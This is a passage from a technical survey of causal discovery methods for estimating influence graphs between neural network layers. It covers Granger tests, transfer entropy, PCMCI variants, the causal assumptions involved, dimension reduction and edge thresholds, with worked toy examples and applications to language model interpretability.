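To decide whether layer X influences layer Y at all, the researcher can fit the model for Y twice. The full model uses the past of every recorded layer, and the restricted model leaves out the past of X. The two are nested, meaning that the restricted model is the full one with some coefficients set to zero. If the full model predicts clearly better, X Granger-causes Y, conditional on the other layers. The usual test statistic is

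$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{RSS}_r - \mathrm{RSS}_f)/q}{\mathrm{RSS}_f/(n-k)}$$

where $\mathrm{RSS}_r$ and $\mathrm{RSS}_f$ are the sums of squared errors of the restricted and the full model, $q$ is the number of coefficients left out, $n$ is the number of samples and $k$ is the number of coefficients in the full model. As a measure of strength, researchers often use the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances.

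| Source and target | Other layer in both models | Error variance without source | With source | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | C | 1 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
| B to C | A | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| A to C | B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A to C | None | 1 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

The true influence of B on C has a log ratio of only 0.11, lower than A's log ratio when B is unrecorded. A's past contains much of the same information as B's past, so adding B improves the prediction only a little. The coefficient is a better measure of how strongly a layer acts, because the log ratio measures how much the layer adds to a prediction.

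The test above covers the whole past of X, so it does not show the delay. To find the delay, the researcher tests one lag of X at a time and keeps the rest of the past, including the other lags of X, in both models. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2017) calls this full conditional independence testing.

### From a block of coefficients to one number

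With 20 components per layer, each pair of layers has a block of 400 coefficients at every lag, but the arrow between them in the layer graph needs only one number.

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squares, combines the coefficients into a single number that stays the same when the principal components are rotated or change sign. In a plain sum, positive and negative entries cancel, and the sign of each component is arbitrary. Summing absolute values avoids this, but rotating the components changes the total.

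| Components of layer A | Coefficients for $b$ | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 0 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.57 and −0.57 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.8 |

The Frobenius norm treats all directions in the source layer alike. The largest singular value of the block instead gives the largest possible response to a push of length 1. The Granger measure also extends to blocks if the determinant of the error covariance matrix replaces the error variance. The measure stays the same under any invertible linear change of the components, so it does not depend on their scale.

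Neither norm can be negative, so estimation error pushes them up. If all 400 true coefficients are zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the Frobenius norm will be about $0.05 \times \sqrt{400} = 1$, which is larger than the norm of the real arrow from A to B. The norm for a pair of layers should therefore be compared with the value the same calculation gives when there is no influence. This baseline is higher for pairs with more components.

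Repeating the calculation for each lag shows how the influence varies with delay. The lag with the largest value is the natural label for the arrow, but an influence spread over several lags is better shown as several arrows.

### Transfer entropy

Regression can miss an influence that is not linear. If $b$ depended on the square of $a_2$, high and low values of $a_2$ would raise it equally and the slope would be zero. Transfer entropy replaces error variance with uncertainty, so it can detect an influence of any shape. Curtis and Bollt (2025), in *Empirical Discovery of Multi-Scale Transfer of Information in Dynamical Systems*, give the basic definition for one lag:

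$$T_{X \to Y} = H(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t) - H(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t, X_t)$$

$H(Y \mid X)$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains when $X$ is known. The difference is the information that the current value of $X$ gives about the next value of $Y$, beyond what the current value of $Y$ gives. To account for other layers, the researcher also conditions both entropies on those layers' pasts.

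For normally distributed variables, transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent. The entropy of a normal variable with variance $\sigma^2$ is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$. Subtracting two such terms leaves

$$T_{X \to Y} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the error variances of the restricted and full models. This is exactly half the Granger log ratio. From A to B it is 0.51 in natural units, or 0.74 bits.

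For other distributions, the researcher has to estimate entropies from samples, which is harder than fitting a regression. Curtis and Bollt tried this on a six-variable simulation in which one three-variable chaotic system drives another. The method found the correct link between the two systems, with a transfer entropy of 0.31 at a lag of one step. It also found a false link from the same driving variable to a neighbour of its target, with a transfer entropy of 0.02 at a lag of two steps. The target acts on that neighbour, so the false link resembles the arrow from A to C in the example network. In outline, their algorithm tests each source given only the target's own past, which would leave such indirect links in place. Some estimates were slightly negative, which true transfer entropy cannot be, and Curtis and Bollt discarded them.

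### PCMCI

A full model conditions on every variable, and each irrelevant one makes real influences harder to detect. Runge and colleagues demonstrate this with 468 months of climate data. Warm water in the tropical Pacific is known to affect temperatures in British Columbia, and a full model gave a partial correlation of 0.10 at a lag of two months. They then added an artificial variable that the Pacific drives but that doesn't affect British Columbia. The partial correlation fell only to 0.09, but the test now detected the link in 53% of simulated cases. Adding six more irrelevant variables reduced the detection rate to 40%.

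Their method, PCMCI, avoids this by first choosing which variables to condition on. The name combines PC, an older algorithm named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, with MCI, short for "momentary conditional independence".

The algorithm first selects candidate parents for each variable at step $t$, the target. It starts with every variable at every lag up to a maximum and drops those that have no association with the target. Then it tests whether each remaining candidate is still associated with the target given the strongest other candidate, and drops those that are not. It repeats the test given the two strongest others, then the three strongest, and so on until there are no more conditions to add.

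**Step 2: test each link given the parents of both ends.** For each source $X^i$, target $X^j$ and lag $\tau$, it tests whether

$$X^i_{t-\tau} \perp X^j_t \;\big|\; \hat{P}(X^j_t) \setminus \{X^i_{t-\tau}\},\; \hat{P}(X^i_{t-\tau})$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and $\hat{P}$ is the set of candidate parents from step 1. If the test rejects independence, the link stays.

In the example network with a maximum lag of 2, $c(t)$ starts with eight candidate parents, four variables at two lags each. Only $b(t-1)$ and $a_2(t-2)$ have a nonzero correlation with it. Given $b(t-1)$, the partial correlation of $a_2(t-2)$ is zero, so it is removed. Given $a_2(t-2)$, the partial correlation of $b(t-1)$ is 0.33, so it stays. For $b(t)$, only $a_2(t-1)$ remains. Step 2 then tests the link from $b$ to $c$ given $a_2(t-2)$, the parent of $b(t-1)$, and again finds 0.33. For the link from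 $a_2$ to $b$, there are no other parents to condition on, so the correlation stays at 0.8. The resulting graph is correct.

Conditioning on the target's parents is enough to expose an indirect link. Conditioning on the source's parents as well deals with autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to stay close to its previous value. Two slowly drifting series often appear related by chance, so a test that treats their steps as independent samples finds too many links. Removing what the parents explain from both the source and the target leaves mostly variation that is new at each step. In simulations by Runge and colleagues with the significance level set at 5%, the PC algorithm's false positive rate reached 25% on some strongly autocorrelated links, while PCMCI's stayed close to 5%.

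On the climate data, PCMCI kept a detection rate above 80% with all the irrelevant variables present. In simulations with 150 steps and five lags, full models found about 80% of the links among five variables but only 40% among 20, and the researchers could not fit them once there were more coefficients than steps. Lasso regression, which shrinks small coefficients to zero, did about as well as PCMCI on average. But even with ten variables, lasso consistently missed some links, whereas PCMCI had a detection rate above 70% for 99% of the links.

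According to *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020), the main choices in using PCMCI are the conditional independence test, the maximum lag, and a significance level for each of the two steps. Partial correlation is the fastest test and suits linear influences. Tests based on flexible regression or information theory can detect nonlinear influences but need more data. Runge and colleagues note that a node can also be a vector. With a test that accepts vectors, a researcher could therefore enter a layer's 20 components as one node and would have no block of coefficients to reduce.

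The partial correlation of 0.33 is useful for deciding whether to draw the arrow, but in perturbation data it is a poor measure of the arrow's strength. Runge and colleagues interpret the test statistic as a measure of causal strength, which allows a fair ranking in unperturbed data. But like any correlation, it grows with the added noise, and noise of variance 16 in $b$ would raise it to 0.92. It therefore makes sense to choose the arrows with PCMCI and then estimate their strengths by regression on the selected parents.

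Measurement noise is a bigger concern for compressed layers. In the same simulations, measurement noise had little effect when it was at most a quarter as large as the system's own noise. When the two were about equally large, PCMCI no longer identified common causes and found too many links. Reducing a layer to a few principal components that represent it poorly could have the same effect.

### Links within one step

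PCMCI considers only lagged links, so it cannot find influence between layers at the same token. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) introduces PCMCI+, an extension that can also find this same-token influence.

Its first phase selects lagged candidates much as before. The second phase adds a link between every pair of variables at the same step, then tests all the links. Each test conditions on the lagged candidates of both linked variables and on a subset of the target's same-step neighbours, starting with the empty subset. If the two variables are independent in any of these tests, the method removes the link.

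The algorithm tries subsets because conditioning on every neighbour at once can create false links. Suppose layers A and B both influence C within a step but don't influence each other. Among the cases where C is high, a low A tends to go with a high B, since something must have raised C. Holding C fixed therefore makes A and B appear related.

The data alone often do not show which way a same-step link points. If the example network ran all its layers within one step, PCMCI+ would correctly remove the link between A and C. But the remaining links would be equally consistent with influence running from A through B to C, from C through B to A, or from B to both. PCMCI+ can use lagged links to resolve some of these cases. In a transformer, the order of the layers determines all these directions, so the researcher can fix them in advance.

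In Runge's simulations with strong autocorrelation and growing numbers of variables, PCMCI+ correctly oriented more than twice the share of same-step links that the alternatives did. When autocorrelation is weak, PCMCI+ performs about as well as the PC algorithm, according to *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023). In October 2026 Runge corrected the first phase's stopping rule, which could end the phase before it had removed every candidate it should. He states that the correction affects neither the numerical results nor the proof that the method finds the right graph with unlimited data.

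Both methods assume that the researcher has recorded all common causes. *Causality for Earth Science* (2024) describes another variant, LPCMCI, whose "L" stands for "latent", meaning hidden.

### Perturbations as contexts

An experiment on a network usually produces many recordings, each with a different perturbation, and joining these recordings can give misleading results. If half of the runs in the example network had a constant push of 2 on both $a_1$ and $c$, the two would rise and fall together across all the runs, and a regression at any single lag would show a false effect of 0.1 from $a_1$ to $c$.

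J-PCMCI+ (the "J" stands for "joint") solves this by taking into account which recording each data point came from. The method, described in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023), adds context variables to the graph. These can influence the system, but the system cannot influence them. Some contexts stay constant within a dataset and differ between datasets, as a fixed perturbation does. Others change over time but are the same in every dataset. For unrecorded contexts, the method uses dummy variables that label the dataset and the time step.

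The algorithm works in four stages:

1. Select lagged candidate parents, as in PCMCI+.
2. Test which recorded contexts influence which variables, ignoring the labels.
3. Test whether the labels explain anything that the recorded contexts do not.
4. Test the links between the system's own variables, given everything found so far.

The order of stages 2 and 3 matters because a dataset's label determines its context exactly. If the algorithm conditioned on the label first, no context could add any information, so every context would appear to have no effect.

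The time label could be useful for language models. If the researcher runs the same text under many perturbations, the input at token 50 is the same every time and shifts all the layers together. The label for token 50 absorbs that shared shift, much like subtracting the average over all the runs at that token. It can therefore replace the unperturbed run in a paired design, to the extent that the effects of the text and the perturbation are additive. This takes many runs because every token needs its own label, and Günther and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct graph only as both the number of datasets and the number of steps grow without limit. The labels also don't account for hidden variables inside the system, such as an unrecorded layer.

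### An application to language models

*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* applied J-PCMCI+ to twelve models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. It draws on a psychiatric theory that explains disorders as symptoms that cause one another. For example, guilt may bring on a depressed mood, which leads to hopelessness and then to more guilt. The researchers asked whether language models contain features that correspond to such symptoms and keep each other active.

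The nodes of their graph are twelve of these features, which they call units. Six represent symptoms of depression, such as guilt and low self-esteem, and six represent symptoms of mania, such as lack of remorse and grandiosity. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations averaged over a sentence, with an extra penalty that forced twelve of its features to detect sentences expressing these symptoms. They did this at four depths in each model and averaged the results, so each unit combines four layers. The graph therefore describes relations between concepts and cannot show which layer influences which.

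The task let each answer directly influence only the answers at the next step. At each of 50 steps, the model answered the same 30 questions about itself, such as whether it tends to feel guilty when accused. For each question, it saw only the other 29 questions and its answers to them from the previous step, in random order. During the first 25 steps, the researchers steered one unit by adding its vector to the residual stream while the model answered the four questions closest to that unit. The remaining 25 steps ran without steering.

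They estimated the links from the 25 steered steps, treating the twelve interventions as separate datasets with known contexts and ten runs each. To test a link between two variables, they used small neural networks to predict both from the other variables, then checked whether the prediction errors were related, at a significance level of 0.01. They allowed links between units only at a lag of one step, and links from each intervention only to its own unit within the same step.

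They then repeated the estimate on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each made by picking one of the ten runs at random for every intervention, and dropped links that appeared in fewer than 70% of the samples. Finally, they fitted an equation predicting each unit from its parents and took the average slope as the strength of each link.

In Qwen3-32B, the paper's most fully reported model, steering one unit gradually activated others, and many stayed active after the steering stopped. The estimated graph had two groups of units that matched the two diagnoses. Links within each group were dense and mostly positive, and they formed loops. Links between the groups were sparser, and their effects were generally small or negative. Larger models had denser graphs and more persistent activity.

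The researchers also tested whether the loops made the units hard to suppress. They gave the models earlier answers in which one or several units were active, and added an instruction to respond normally. The instruction worked less well when several units were active. Larger models followed it better overall, but the gap between the two conditions widened with size. In most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, the instruction worked better when several units were active. The researchers argue that a mere tendency to stay consistent with earlier text would have produced this reverse pattern in all the models, though they accept that the experiments do not rule out every other explanation.

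The bootstrap is a reasonable guard against links that depend on a few unusual runs. Such links are a risk because each sample contains only 288 transitions from one step to the next. But the 70% rule measures how stable a link is, so it doesn't remove false links produced by a bias that affects every run equally.

One possible source of such a bias is the rule that steering acts only on the steered unit. The researchers justify this rule by showing that steering a unit activates it, but that does not rule out effects on other units. If steering guilt also raised depressed mood in the same answer, the algorithm would have no correct link to explain the rise. Because the steering continued for 25 steps, guilt would also have been high one step earlier, so the algorithm could wrongly infer a lagged link from guilt to depressed mood.

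The lag of one step is also an assumption. The task justifies it, since the model receives nothing older than its previous answers, but the study provides no evidence that J-PCMCI+ can discover delays in a language model. The influence also travels through text. A link from guilt to depressed mood means that the model writes more depressed answers after reading its own guilty ones. The questions explicitly name the symptoms, and the prompt states that the model is capable of subjective experience. The paper notes that the task is far from an ordinary conversation.

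The link strengths are predictions about what an intervention would do, because the researchers calculated them by changing a unit's value in the fitted equations, not in the language model. The graph does not use the 25 steps after the steering stopped, so the researchers could have tested the predictions on them. They used these steps instead to show that activity persists, which is consistent with loops in general but does not test individual links.

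## When the estimated graph can be read causally

The estimators in the previous section return coefficients for any data, but a nonzero coefficient from layer B to layer C describes a cause only if changing B, with the other recorded layers held fixed, would change C. Regression on a known random perturbation needs few assumptions to support this causal reading. Vector autoregression, Granger tests and PCMCI compare the layers with one another and need more assumptions. Between them, they rely on causal sufficiency, faithfulness, the right lags, stable coefficients, an adequate functional form and enough independent noise.

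### Common causes that nobody recorded

Causal sufficiency requires a record of every common cause of the recorded variables. A climate scientist can rarely be sure of having recorded them all. In a neural network the researcher could record everything, so any gaps come from choices such as leaving out some layers, some token positions or most of the principal components. The input is also a common cause because it drives every layer. Subtracting the unperturbed run removes the input's direct contribution, but the discarded principal components are harder to deal with.

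A variant of the example network shows the error that follows. Layer B works as before, but C now depends on A and not on B:

$$c(t) = 0.5\,a_2(t-2) + \text{noise of variance } 0.75$$

The correct graph has an arrow from A to B with lag 1, an arrow from A to C with lag 2, and no arrow from B to C. A regression that includes $a_2$ correctly leaves out the arrow from B to C, because the coefficient of $b$ is $(0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.8)/(1 - 0.8^2) = 0$.

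Now suppose the researcher keeps 90% of the variance of A's ordinary activations, which discards $a_2$. The correlation of $b$ with $c$ one step later is 0.40, and no remaining variable accounts for it, so the estimated graph has a false arrow from B to C. If all the variables are normally distributed, the remaining data have the same distribution as data from a network in which $b$ acts on $c$ with a coefficient of 0.4, so no statistical test on those data can distinguish the two networks, however many runs there are.

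### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness requires that causally connected variables are statistically dependent. Suppose A also acts on C directly in the original network, with a coefficient of −0.4 and a lag of two steps. This direct effect exactly cancels the effect through B, so $a_2$ and $c$ are uncorrelated.

Regressing $c$ on both $a_2$ and $b$ still gives the right coefficients, −0.4 and 0.5. But the PC algorithm permanently removes a link as soon as one test shows no association, so it would drop the link from A to C. Regressing $c$ on $b$ alone then gives 0.18 instead of 0.5 for the strength of the link from B to C.

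Exact cancellation would be very unlikely if the weights were arbitrary. Training may make it less so, given the counterweight neurons and mutually correcting layers described earlier. Near-cancellation is also a problem in small samples. In the earlier example of compensation, where the direct coefficient is −0.3, the total effect of 0.1 is only about one standard error with 100 unpaired runs.

### Lags, coefficients and curves

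The model has to include every lag at which a direct effect occurs. If the researcher records $a_2$ in the variant network but sets the maximum lag to 1, the regression omits $a_2(t-2)$, which then acts as a hidden common cause. The false arrow from B to C returns, again with a coefficient of 0.4.

In a recurrent network with every layer recorded, the wiring shows how long a direct effect can take. But attention can reach back to the first token of a text, so the 20-token limit Song and colleagues used is a practical compromise that leaves out some possible direct effects.

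The coefficients must be stable because the estimators fit a single set of coefficients to all the data. Suppose the original network has two modes, each active on half of the inputs, and both of its coefficients change sign between modes. The effect of $a_2$ on $b$ is 0.8 in one mode and −0.8 in the other, so it averages to zero. The effect of $b$ on $c$ also averages to zero. But the effect of $a_2$ on $c$ is 0.4 in both modes, because the two sign changes cancel. The pooled estimate therefore misses both correct arrows and includes a false direct arrow from A to C.

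Recurrent and looped networks apply the same weights at every step, but the effects can still vary because attention depends on the text and the slope of a nonlinear unit depends on its input. Fitting each kind of input separately helps if the researcher knows which kinds to separate.

An inadequate functional form can also make a false influence appear, as well as hide a real one. Suppose $b$ and $c$ in the variant network depend on the square of $a_2$, with the same coefficients of 0.8 and 0.5 and the same noise in $b$, and that $a_2$ is normally distributed. A linear regression of $c$ on $a_2$ and $b$ gives $a_2$ a coefficient of zero and $b$ a coefficient of about 0.49. The regression includes the true cause, $a_2$, but cannot adjust for its squared effect because it allows only linear effects. It gives $b$ a nonzero coefficient because $b$ is correlated with $a_2^2$.

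A linear model is more reasonable when the perturbations are small. The proportional responses that Jaca and colleagues measured suggest this, though the slopes can still differ between inputs.

### Layers that fix one another exactly

Most causal discovery methods assume that each variable has some random variation of its own. The layers of a trained network usually have none, because each layer is an exact function of its input. This is a serious problem for conditional independence tests. If the conditioning variables exactly determine one of the two tested variables, that variable becomes a constant, which is independent of everything. The test then finds no link, whether or not there is one.

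For example, if the noise is removed from layer B in the original example network, then $b(t) = 0.8\,a_2(t-1)$. Given $a_2$, $b$ is constant and therefore independent of $c$, even though $b$ is the only direct cause of $c$. Likewise, $a_2$ is constant given $b$. The partial correlation formula gives 0/0 in both cases. A regression cannot separate $a_2$ from $b$ either, just as it could not with paired data when the researcher perturbed only A. Depending on the order of its tests, an algorithm could remove the link between $a_2$ and $c$, the link between $b$ and $c$, or both. Faithfulness fails here too, although no effects cancel.

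When a transformer processes a fixed text, the residual stream after layer 8, taken over all tokens, determines every later layer. If a researcher conditions on that whole stream, layers 9 to 32 are constant, so no test can find a link between them.

Keeping only 20 components per layer makes the tests possible again, because the discarded components still vary between inputs. But this variation is not independent noise, because one discarded component can act on several later layers, as $a_2$ acts on both $b$ and $c$ in the variant network. The reduction therefore violates causal sufficiency. Random noise that the researcher adds to each layer separately is a safer source of variation, since no earlier layer determines it.

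### What randomising one layer supports

If the researcher adds random noise to layer A alone, any systematic response to that noise in a later layer is an effect of A. In the variant network, the total effects of A measured this way are 0.8 on B after one step and 0.5 on C after two. The design used by He and Toyoizumi, which adds noise to a lower layer and measures the response in a higher one, supports claims of this kind.

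It does not support claims about arrows between the later layers. The noise reaches B and C by separate paths and makes them vary together, as the comparison with the original network shows:

| Variance of noise added to $a_2$ | B acts on C: correlation | Slope | B does not act on C: correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

These are the correlations and slopes of $b$ with $c$ one step later, calculated without $a_2$. The perturbation strengthened the false arrow from 0.40 to 0.91, slightly above the real one. It would be a mistake to trust the graph more because the data came from an intervention, since the intervention was on A and the false arrow starts at B.

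Since the researcher knows the added noise, they can include it in the regression. This brings the slope in the variant back to 0.40, which removes the error the perturbation added but leaves the false arrow that was there before. Subtracting the unperturbed run does not remove the false arrow either. The responses of $b$ and $c$ are then 0.8 and 0.5 times the noise, so $b$ predicts $c$ perfectly, with a slope of 0.625.

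The change in slope from 0.40 to 0.60 could be a sign of a hidden common cause. In a linear network without one, the slope should not depend on how much noise the researcher adds upstream, and in the original network it stays at 0.50. But a curved response could also change the slope, so only randomising B itself tests the arrow from B to C. In a network with 32 layers, adding noise to the first layer supports claims about at most 31 of the 496 possible arrows.

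### Layers as groups of units

A layer graph treats each layer as one node, but the influences are between individual units. Wahl, Ninad and Runge (2023) worked out in *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* which assumptions still hold when variables are grouped this way. They start from a graph over single variables, divide the variables into groups, and draw an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first acts directly on any member of the second.

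Under the Markov property, variables that the graph separates are statistically independent given the variables that separate them. This property carries over from variables to groups. Full faithfulness does not, but a limited form does. If two groups are independent given some set of other groups, no arrow joins them.

The reason is that one unit in a group can receive an influence while a different unit sends one out. Suppose layer B has a second unit, $b_2$. Layer A acts only on $b$, only $b_2$ acts on C, and $b$ and $b_2$ are unconnected. The group graph correctly has arrows from A to B and from B to C, but A has no effect on C. Wahl and colleagues call A an apparent cause of C, rather than a true one.

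Each arrow in such a graph still describes a real influence. A chain of arrows does too if, in every intermediate group, influence can travel from any unit that receives it from the previous group to a unit that passes it to the next. Units in the same transformer layer do not act on each other, so this condition holds only if the units that receive an influence also pass it on.

The estimated graph is more likely to be causally readable for a recurrent layer, because the layer's units can act on each other over time. If every unit's influence eventually reaches every other unit in its group, every chain of arrows in a graph without lags represents a true causal relation, though full faithfulness can still fail.

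Wahl and colleagues cite simulations on random graphs in which faithfulness often failed for groups when connections were sparse but rarely when they were dense. This is mildly reassuring for trained networks, because their weights are mostly dense. Measuring the total effect of A on C is still safer than inferring it from two arrows.

### How averages and components change independence

Reducing a group to one number adds a separate problem, because it can make dependent groups look independent and independent groups look dependent.

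Wahl, Ninad and Runge (2022), in *Vector Causal Inference between Two Groups of Variables*, illustrate the loss of dependence with two components that have opposite effects. Suppose two units of a layer have equal variance and act on $b$ with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5. Their average is uncorrelated with $b$, although each unit has a strong effect. The standard example outside neural networks is cholesterol. Two types have opposite effects on heart disease, so studies of total cholesterol reached contradictory conclusions.

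The 2023 paper on variable groups also gives an example of false dependence. Two units, $W_1$ and $W_2$, drive two other variables:

$$Y = W_1 + 2W_2 + \eta_Y, \qquad Z = W_1 + 2W_2 + \eta_Z$$

All the noise terms are independent, so $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given both units. But if the researcher conditions only on the average of $W_1$ and $W_2$, one $W_2$ remains in each equation, because twice the average accounts only for $W_1 + W_2$. If all the independent terms have variance 1, the partial correlation between $Y$ and $Z$ is then 1/3 instead of 0. Conditioning on $W_1 + 2W_2$, which is also a single number, would give 0, so the error comes from the choice of summary.

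Han, Qiu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Impact of Dimension Reduction on Graphical Structures*, distinguish two cases that matter for layer graphs. If two groups of variables are independent without any conditioning, any summary of one is independent of any summary of the other, so reduction can hide an unconditional dependence but cannot create one. If the analysis conditions on a third group, reduction can either hide or create a dependence between the first two.

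Total effects are safer to read causally than direct effects, because a regression on a known random perturbation does not condition on any other layer. Reducing the response to a few components may hide a total effect, but apart from sampling error it cannot produce a false one. Estimating a direct effect requires conditioning on the layers in between, and if the retained components describe those layers badly, the graph can contain false arrows.

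Han and colleagues also note that, for normally distributed data, randomly chosen directions almost never remove an unconditional dependence completely. However, principal components are not chosen at random, and the first component of layer A contains none of $a_2$.

### When a linear reduction preserves the graph

Han and colleagues studied undirected graphs, in which two groups are linked if they remain dependent given all the others. They call a reduction graph-homotopic if the summaries have the same links as the original groups. For normally distributed data, a missing link corresponds to a zero in the inverse covariance matrix, so a reduction is graph-homotopic if it preserves the pattern of zeros.

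They assume that each group consists of one hidden factor, multiplied by a set of loadings, plus noise. If the noise is independent between groups, the factors have the same links as the raw data exactly when

$$(\Sigma_Y^{-1})_{ij} = 0 \iff \left((\Sigma_Y + \Phi)^{-1}\right)_{ij} = 0$$

for every pair of groups. Here $\Sigma_Y$ is the covariance matrix of the factors and $\Phi$ is a diagonal matrix that describes how much noise obscures each factor. Adding noise to the factors must therefore neither create nor remove a zero.

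Even a simple chain fails this condition. With $a_2$, $b$ and $c$ from the original example network as the factors, each shifted by its lag, the partial correlation of $a_2$ and $c$ given $b$ is zero. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each factor raises it to 0.11, because the noisy version of $b$ no longer accounts for everything that passes through B.

For principal components, Han and colleagues give sufficient conditions called the latent rotation model. All groups have the same number of components, and each component correlates only with the matching component of another group. For any two groups, all matching pairs of components have equally strong correlations. If these conditions hold, graphs based on the first components and graphs based on the second components should agree. They recommend comparing the two, since a large difference makes it very likely that the conditions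 fail.

Trained layers are unlikely to meet these conditions. Layer A already violates them, because its first component is related to nothing while its second affects $b$. Still, the comparison is easy to make and can reveal a bad reduction without further perturbations.

Han and colleagues used brain scans of 478 healthy people to test how much the choice of summary matters. They divided each scan into 264 regions and summarised each region by its median, its first principal component or a factor model. Between any two methods, 15–19% of the links in one conditional graph were missing from the other, compared with only 5–7% for graphs without conditioning. Nobody knows the correct graph for these data, so the figures measure disagreement and not error, but the difference between the two kinds of graph fits the theory.

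### Choosing the reduction with the graph in mind

If the trouble comes from compressing before estimating the graph, one remedy is to do both together. *Directed Cyclic Graph for Causal Discovery from Multivariate Functional Data* (Roy, Wong and Ni, 2023) gives two reasons to do so. The components with the most variance may not have the most influence, as described earlier, and a two-step procedure treats the estimated components as exact, which makes the final graph appear more certain than it is.

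Their method, designed for curves such as brain recordings, estimates the components and the graph in a single Bayesian model. They prove that the data determine the graph, assuming that there are no hidden common causes, that the noise driving the causal components is not normally distributed, and that the part of each variable outside its causal components is independent of the corresponding parts of the others. A researcher who adds the noise can choose a distribution that isn't normal. These remaining parts are much less likely to be independent in a network, where every layer processes the same input.

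In *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) still summarize the vectors before inferring the graph, but they also check the summaries. They define three scores for how well the independence results from the summaries agree with partial knowledge from the full vectors. A wrapper called Adag adjusts the summary until the chosen score reaches a desired level. It works with any method that builds a graph from conditional independence tests, provided the summary is adjustable. For a layer, the researcher could adjust the number of principal components.

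The check does not require knowing the correct graph, which makes it attractive for neural networks. But agreement with the full vectors helps only if the results from those vectors are sound. Ninad and colleagues assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes between the vectors, and they acknowledge that conditional independence tests are hard in high dimensions. They tested the method on synthetic data and a simulated climate model, not on neural networks. In a neural network, with thousands of units per layer and no independent noise, the results from the full vectors could be as unreliable as those from the summary.

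They also argue that a link between summaries can be evidence about the underlying vectors even when the summaries are not themselves causes. On this view, a researcher could use total cholesterol to test whether cholesterol affects heart disease, as long as the conclusion is about the pair of cholesterol types rather than the total. Similarly, an arrow estimated from principal components may support a claim about two layers without showing that the components are meaningful causes.

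### Ranking dependencies without claiming causes

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, take a more modest approach. Their method, CircuitLasso, uses ordinary forward passes and predicts each activation from those computed before it:

$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \lVert X - A^\top X \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

$X$ holds the activations, $A$ holds the coefficients, and the second term pushes weak coefficients to zero. The graph can contain only arrows that follow the order of computation, which the architecture guarantees.

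Yin and colleagues accept that the other assumptions hold only approximately. Causal sufficiency fails because the residual stream carries contributions that the model leaves out. Activations are deterministic, so they treat the model's residual as the error of a linear approximation, not as independent noise. They therefore do not claim identifiability (that the data determine the correct graph), and they use the coefficients to rank dependencies, not to measure causal effects.

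This is a sensible way to use a regression on a network, but the penalty doesn't make the resulting map as conservative as they claim. They argue that it removes weak links, whether these come from omitted causes or small real effects, but an omitted cause can also produce a strong link. In the variant network, the false arrow from B to C has a coefficient of 0.40, not far below the true 0.50 in the original, so a penalty that removed the false link might well remove the true one.

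Yin and colleagues applied the method to sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One link in the estimated graph joined a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They call this link spurious and suggest that it appears because the two kinds of words often occur in the same sentences.

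A fairer test needs networks whose graphs are known. Yin and colleagues used InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, and counted missing and false links as errors. On the 16 main synthetic cases, the correct graphs had an average of 3.3 links, so an empty graph would have had 3.3 errors per case. CircuitLasso made about 2.4. It missed 1.90 links per case, more than half of the correct ones, and added 0.44 false ones.

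The strongest intervention-based method in the comparison estimates the effects of interventions from gradients. It did only slightly better, with 1.65 missing links and 0.54 false ones, so the use of ordinary forward passes does not fully explain the many missing links.

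## Choosing the threshold for an edge

The estimated influence of one layer on another is rarely exactly zero, even when there is no true influence, so researchers need a cut-off for drawing an arrow. They often use a single cut-off to decide both whether an influence differs from zero and whether it is large enough to matter.

### Significance and size

A significance test only addresses whether an influence differs from zero. With $n$ independent samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a correlation passes the usual 5% test if its magnitude exceeds $1.96/\sqrt{n}$. This threshold is 0.062 with 1,000 samples and 0.002 with a million, where a correlation at the threshold accounts for 0.0004% of the variance.

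In a transformer, almost every earlier layer has some effect on every later one, so with enough tokens almost every pair passes a significance test for a nonzero effect. The graph therefore gets denser as the researcher collects more data, although the network has not changed. The test is even less informative in paired runs, which compare the network with and without the perturbation on the same input. The network is deterministic, so any response larger than rounding error is a real effect on that input, and only its size and its average over other inputs are uncertain.

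A sensible way to express the minimum effect size is as the number of standard deviations the target moves when the source moves by one standard deviation. In the example network, $a_2$, $b$ and $c$ all have a standard deviation of 1, so the direct effects are still 0.8 and 0.5 in these units. The standard deviations should come from unperturbed runs, so that they measure the layers' normal variation and the result does not depend on how much noise the researcher adds.

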